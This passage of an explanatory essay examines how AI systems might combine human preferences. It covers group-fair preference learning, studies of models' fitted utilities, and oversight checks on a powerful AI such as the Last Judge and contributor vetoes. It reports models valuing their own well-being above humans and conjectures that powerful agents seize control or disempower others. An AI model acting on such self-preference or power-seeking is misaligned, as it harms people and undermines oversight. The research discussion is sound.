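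Some studies use simulated disagreement. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, divided equally into those who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. This is a clear test of whether a method can find separate groups, but real people rarely fall into three equal groups with known preferences.

In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth published *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, which used real scores that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They simulated one comparison from each person's scores for training, and set aside some people's scores to measure how satisfied each group would be. The groups overlapped and included people of a particular age, coffee experts, parents and people who work from home. Every method had to serve a random mixture of the coffees, in fairly close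 to equal shares.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| A separate mixture for each combination of groups | **1.08** |
| Equal shares of all four coffees, with no training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups, and its worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee chosen at random. The new method learns one policy that can serve people different mixtures depending on their groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that it can match the best possible worst-case bound for every group at once and come close to perfect for any group whose members share a favourite.

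The main comparison left out RLHF, the most common method, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at ratings they had set aside. The larger limitation is that people can drink different coffees, so satisfying one person doesn't require disappointing another. Similarly, a chatbot can mention the Pell Grant only to students who might need it, and giving different people different answers may resolve much of the disagreement about how chatbots should answer. But in the valley, Ana can't have her dam if Ben has his park, so the AI would still need a rule for deciding between them.

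### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

The experiments described so far concern the scores developers use in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained language models make choices that fit a utility function of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and made 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order.

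They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, they compare this with a program that answers at random, for which the same procedure predicts 50.3 per cent. More capable models were also more consistent, and the largest ones ranked three outcomes in a circle less than 1 per cent of the time.

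The most widely discussed result concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a utility curve of the form a × ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives. They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that the model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

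Logarithms make such ratios hard to interpret. Suppose that going from one life to ten raises the fitted utility by only 0.2. A preference of 0.2 for one country over another then gives an exchange rate of ten to one. If the model were twice as sensitive to the number of lives, the same preference would give a rate of only about three to one. A very high ratio can therefore come from a strong bias between countries or from low sensitivity to the number of lives, which is also a common human failing.

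Forcing a model to choose can also affect the preferences it shows. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model valued them equally. When the researchers removed the midpoint, its answers ranked the countries. A tie-breaker like this would settle only cases that are otherwise equal, and it gives no reason to expect that the model would sacrifice ten people for one. A defender of the original study could still say that a consistent tie-breaker is a preference, and that an AI will sometimes have to choose.

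Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much the task around a question affects the answer. They measured the preferences of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, among 50 outcomes, both in a neutral setting and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. Human life was among the least stable subjects. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when writing the school essay, but it did so for none of them in the neutral setting.

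Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, setting the utility of "no change" to zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio differs from the number of lives that the earlier study calculated. It becomes erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the most extreme shifts. The results still give good reason to doubt that any one exchange rate describes a model in general, but they leave the broad ordering that Mazeika and colleagues found largely intact.

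It is also unclear how far the fitted utilities guide what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when it is tied to an outcome with a higher fitted utility, and found no such effect. More than half of its 8,400 blind comparisons of the work were ties. Both results could be right, since naming a painting takes no effort. Together they give little support to the idea that these models pursue total utility across everything they do.

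### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a group of people. They simulated a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a contested question. A language model played citizens whose profiles came from United States census data, and the researchers recorded how the simulated citizens divided on each choice. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to reproduce those divisions. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on choices it had not seen in training, and its political leanings moved away from the cluster formed by most other models.

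This shows that fairly simple training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It doesn't show that the target represents the public, because no real citizen took part. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) casts doubt on using language models to stand in for people, even for choices between flights, hotel rooms and flats. It concludes that when models are asked in several ways how much a described person would value each option, no single set of dollar values fits their answers. If the person's preferences are consistent, at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

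Better simulations would still miss intensity, because the researchers recorded only how the citizens divided on each choice.

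## Checking the result, and aiming at something other than one total

None of these rules for combining preferences is safe enough to trust unchecked, so the builders of a very capable AI might want to examine its plans before letting it act. They could also avoid asking it to maximise a total.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main check is the Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the future the AI predicts and can only approve or reject it, without asking for changes. The check follows from his general rule that programmers shouldn't trust anything until they have seen that it works better than they do. He wasn't sure a judge would be necessary, and he expected that setting one up safely would be hard.

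A judge would probably stop the larger park, because Ana and Cara would obviously lose their homes so that Ben could have a slightly better park. A judge would be less useful if the AI misjudged how much Cara disapproves of her grudge and built the ordinary park instead of the dam. The valley would look pleasant, and the judge couldn't tell from looking at it that Ana should have had her way.

A good future can also look terrible. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies people today. For example, the AI might predict that humanity will let infants develop into strange minds of their own instead of growing up as their parents hoped. The judge would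 see the grieving parents, read the philosophers' justification, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down because of this.

The judge would see only a tiny part of the future. Suppose the AI's plan torments 10,000 people out of 8 billion, and the judge spends a year looking at randomly chosen lives, one a minute for eight hours a day. The judge would see about 175,000 lives and have only a 20 per cent chance of coming across any of the victims. The judge would therefore have to rely on the AI to pick out what matters, and an AI with a faulty idea of harm might leave out the harm. Arbital also warns that a simulated future might contain things that would take over the mind of anyone who saw them.

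### Catching errors without steering the result

People who check the result can use the check to impose their own values. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build an AI that acts on CEV and look at the future it would produce before switching it on. That future has no glorious deaths in battle, which horrifies them so much that they change the design. If they refuse on principle to look, they avoid this temptation, but they also miss a programming error that turns the world into paperclips.

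Yudkowsky would let programmers refuse to run an AI they dislike, because that leaves humanity no worse off than before, but he would not let them edit what it does. He tests this rule by asking what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were honestly trying not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to check that humanity ended up following Islam, so he has to accept the same restriction on his own hopes.

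But anyone who can switch the AI off and try again can steer it by rejecting results until they get one that suits them. Suppose one in ten reasonable definitions of volition produces a future that especially favours the programmers. The programmers then have a 10 per cent chance of getting such a future on the first attempt, 27 per cent within three attempts and 81 per cent within sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Arbital describes a way to limit what programmers learn from each attempt: a single volunteer views the result in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

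Repeated attempts are risky even if nobody is tempted. Arbital points out that after a dozen failures, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of a flaw the judge can see, a 9 per cent chance of having only flaws the judge can't see, and a 1 per cent chance of being sound. A team that tries once has a 9 per cent chance of launching a flawed AI, which rises to about 65 per cent if the team keeps trying until an attempt passes, up to twelve times.

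### A check by the contributors' idealised wishes

Arbital's check by the project's contributors requires nobody to look. In the case it is meant for, 90 per cent of people would allow the ownership of artificial people as slaves, even on reflection. They would enjoy this so much that they would outbid the objecting minority even in a moral parliament. The AI would go through up to five steps:

1. It works out everyone's CEV.
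2. It works out the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and uses it only to accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If the contributors' CEV rejects the result, the AI works out everyone's CEV again. This time it leaves out any part of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard what others want and how they fare.
4. The contributors' CEV accepts or rejects this fallback.
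5. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The AI would run the first result that passed. Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, arguing that someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others leave him out without his consent.

The AI also has to keep strategic voting out of the check. Suppose the contributors would value everyone's CEV at 6 and the fallback at 8. They would reject a tolerable result to get the fallback, so Arbital would have the AI ask only whether the result is too horrible to allow. The AI would also work out everyone's CEV as if nobody cared about being checked. Otherwise, people's extrapolated wishes might change to please the contributors, who would then influence the future without casting a vote.

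This would probably deal with the slaveholders, and with Gregg's wish to burn Steve as a heretic. It might not exclude an inquisitor who wants to burn Steve to save his soul, since the inquisitor cares how Steve fares. The check is also weak against an extreme trade-off that harms only a few people. If the AI's plan cures every disease for 8 billion people but ruins Cara, the contributors can only accept or reject the whole plan, and they may well decide it isn't horrible enough to reject.

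The contributors are hardly a neutral group either. Arbital discusses weighting them by what they achieved or by what people could reasonably have expected them to achieve. If money counts as a contribution, one investor could have more weight than all the engineers combined.

### When the judge is an extrapolation too

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that an off switch doesn't remove the need to work out what the AI should aim at. He considers giving the switch to an extrapolated version of a person. The switch might fail. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal is right. Sensible people might disable it after it stopped several launches, because they thought it was malfunctioning and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse.

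The switch might also work perfectly and still not protect anyone. Suppose the builders want to extrapolate Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure extrapolates something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind understands what has happened. But because it didn't come from a human, it feels it has no right to veto a human project, and it approves an AI that will torment Steve. Neither Steve nor the AI objects, because Steve never understood what was wrong with the plan and the AI's goals come from its builders' definitions, including the mistaken one.

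Cederborg thinks it could make things worse to add a safeguard requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. If a mind called Dave approves of any procedure that produces Dave, the requirement favours minds like Dave over any version of Steve that understands the problem and objects to it. The requirement can also hide a mistake that the judge and the AI's goal have in common, because a mind that noticed the mistake would reject the procedure that produced it and fail the test. Arbital's staged check has this weakness because it uses CEV to check CEV.

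This story doesn't apply directly to Yudkowsky's original judge, who is an ordinary person. Someone shown a future in which Steve is screaming could stop the AI without knowing which definition was wrong. An extrapolated judge might understand far more of the future, but an ordinary one is less likely to share the AI's mistakes. The builders could use both and launch only if both approved.

Cederborg accepts that a judge can help, as a seat belt helps a driver who still tries to avoid crashing. But he thinks it could leave some people worse off. If the AI's goal gives Bill no say over which preferences about him the AI adopts, a judge that prevents technical failures may help the builders achieve a goal that is terrible for him. Cederborg and Chi argue that having no research project devoted to analysing such goals is a serious mistake, though Chi disagrees with some of the details.

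### Whether "don't kill everyone" survives addition

Armstrong hopes that a person's own preferences might do some of the judge's work. Suppose an AI extrapolates someone's wishes about pain, autonomy and personal growth badly and concludes that it should kill everyone. If the faulty extrapolation scores 30 in favour and the person's general preference against killing everyone scores 100 against, the total is −70 and the AI doesn't do it. Armstrong adds that a very intelligent AI should recognise any disaster we can easily recognise, such as ending all human contact because contact sometimes hurts.

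Adding up people's scores preserves this protection in the clearest case. If 8 billion people each score extinction at −100, the total is −800 billion, and a few people who want the world to end can't outweigh that on any reasonable scale. Variance normalisation could still let a single person outweigh it if extinction were the only outcome he wanted.

The protection is much weaker when a plan kills only some people. Suppose a plan kills 1 per cent of humanity. Each of the 80 million victims loses 100 units, and each survivor gains 2 units but loses 0.5 from being upset by the killing. The victims lose 8 billion units in total and the survivors gain 7.92 billion × 1.5, or 11.88 billion, so the AI goes ahead. If the killing upset each survivor by 1 unit instead, the plan would narrowly fail. People's preference against killing everyone doesn't apply to this plan, so the victims have to rely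 on how much strangers care about them.

A general preference can also be outweighed. An AI that would never choose certain extinction might still accept a 1 per cent risk of it, which subtracts 8 billion units on this scale, if each person gained more than 1 unit in return. Armstrong's argument therefore works for an obvious and universal disaster but gives little assurance against extreme trade-offs between people. He also considers a Last Judge a sensible precaution, especially when an error would do more harm than a perfect result would do good.

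### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley responded to Arrhenius's theorem about populations by proposing an objective that leaves some comparisons undecided. He doesn't think learning from people's choices would avoid the problem, because those choices contain the same conflicts.

Such theorems often involve comparisons that form a circle. Suppose three attractive principles imply that population B is better than A, that C is better than B, and that A is better than C. No ranking can satisfy all three. A partial ordering lets the AI treat two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Eckersley proves that the AI has to leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided. If it left open only the comparison between A and C, it would still accept that B is better than A and C is better than B. It would then have to accept that C is better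 than A, which contradicts the third principle.

Alternatively, the AI could give each ranking a probability. Suppose it thinks these three rankings, from best to worst, are equally likely: C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C. It then gives each principle a two-thirds chance of being right. Eckersley proves that no assignment of probabilities can give all three principles a higher chance than that. In a circle of m comparisons, the AI must give at least one principle a 1/m or greater chance of being wrong.

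When an AI can't rank its options, it could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random. Eckersley suggests that it could also look harder for a clearly better option, do research that might break the tie, or treat the options as equally good. If its uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, it could act when one option is well ahead of the others and ask for supervision when none is. He accepts that such an AI would sometimes violate a principle, but not always the same one.

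These rules have drawbacks. Research and supervision take time, which is a serious problem if a flood is coming. Treating incomparable options as equal can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the AI can't rank the dam and the park, and plans a dam with a fish ladder, which everyone prefers to a dam without one. It might swap this plan for the park, and then swap the park for a dam without the ladder. Neither swap seems to make things worse, but the AI ends up with a plan that everyone likes less than the first. It could avoid this by remembering which plans it has given up.

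Eckersley is mainly concerned with conflicts between ethical principles, but the builders could apply his idea to the lack of a common unit for comparing people's preferences. They could have the AI prefer one plan to another only if the first has the higher total under every reasonable set of weights. The table shows the result of using this rule in the valley, starting from the original scales.

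| Range allowed for each person's weight | Farms or dam | Farms or park | Farms or larger park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds to one and a half | farms | farms | farms |
| Half to double | undecided | farms | farms |
| A tenth to ten times | undecided | undecided | undecided |

With weights between half and double, the AI rejects the larger park without settling how Ana's wishes compare with Ben's. If the builders are so unsure that they allow weights from a tenth to ten times, the AI can no longer tell whether the farms are better, and Ana and Cara's homes depend on what it does when it is undecided. They would keep their homes if the AI's rule is to do nothing, but might lose them if it chooses at random.

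Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares this to how totalitarian movements have often relied on moral certainty. Neither conjecture has a proof. The second may be wrong, because control over resources is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that is unsure which goal is right might still want to take control while it finds out.

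### Limited tasks first

Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first very capable AI. An open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a limited one, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated enough that the AI would first have to learn what people mean by them. It would be safer to start with a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited tasks people give it. One task might be a fairly simple act that removes the immediate danger from other AI projects. CEV would be a plan for what to do afterwards.

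A limited task avoids many of the comparisons that a total requires. An AI designing a dam to survive a once-in-a-century flood doesn't need to compare Ana's utility with Ben's, because the valley's council decides whether to build the dam. But someone still has to choose the tasks. If one company chooses them, its employees may decide things for Ana, Ben and Cara that they never discussed. Some limited tasks, such as stopping other dangerous AI projects, would also still affect the whole world.

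The delay would give people time to agree on what comes next. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would want an AI that used the other's figure, or a figure halfway between, but both could accept one that worked out the answer from evidence. Agreeing will be easier before they know the answer. In the same way, people might agree on a procedure for combining their wishes while nobody knows who will gain from it. Cederborg replies that no proposal like this is sure to create a delay, and that any delay may be too short.

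### Norms for many systems

Even later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many systems, each following standards for its social role that the people it affects have negotiated. They think a numerical score can work for a limited system that helps with tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, because people can usually say how much quality is worth to them in money. A score is less suitable for an assistant that accompanies a person through life, because people's preferences change and may conflict from one situation to another. Such an assistant should follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

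In the valley, Ben's assistant could help him argue for the larger park but could not forge a survey or take anyone's house. The rule about houses doesn't depend on how much Ben wants the park, so multiplying his utilities by ten would gain him nothing. Ben has reason to accept the rule because it also protects his own house.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist approaches, which involve finding principles that people could agree to live by. In one version, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the best principle is the one whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative. Eight billion people who would each gain a trivial benefit from Cara's ruin couldn't add their claims together, so Cara's objection would prevail. Ben would still lose his home to the dam that saves the town downstream, because each person who would otherwise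 drown has a stronger objection than his.

This version handles both cases better than a cap on losses does, but the builders still have to compare harms between people. They have to know that drowning is worse for a townsperson than losing his home is for Ben. The rule also doesn't protect against a single enormous claim, because the being in constant agony that Chappell describes would have a stronger objection than anyone else to almost any principle that left it without relief.

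The main objection to norm-based proposals is that people also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should count when a standard is contested. If everyone has to agree, Gregg can refuse any rule that protects heretics, and the result depends on what happens when there is no agreement. If a majority decides, it can adopt a rule that permits persecution. The builders could count only reasonable objections, but then they would have to decide whose objections are reasonable, much as they would have to decide which preferences are hostile.

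A defender can answer that many separate rules are easier to live with than one total, because people can change the rules for a medical assistant without reopening those for a court, and a mistake in one system doesn't determine everyone's future. People may not need the same rule for everyone if a system can serve different groups differently, as Brodkey and colleagues' method did with coffee.

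Separate systems can each stay within their limits and still use up a resource they share. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has an assistant that may take up to a five-hundredth of the river's water, a limit that seemed modest when the farmers agreed on it. If every assistant takes its full allowance, the river will run dry, because the allowances add up to twice the water it holds. The farmers would then need another rule for the river as a whole, and that rule would have to settle which farms get less water.
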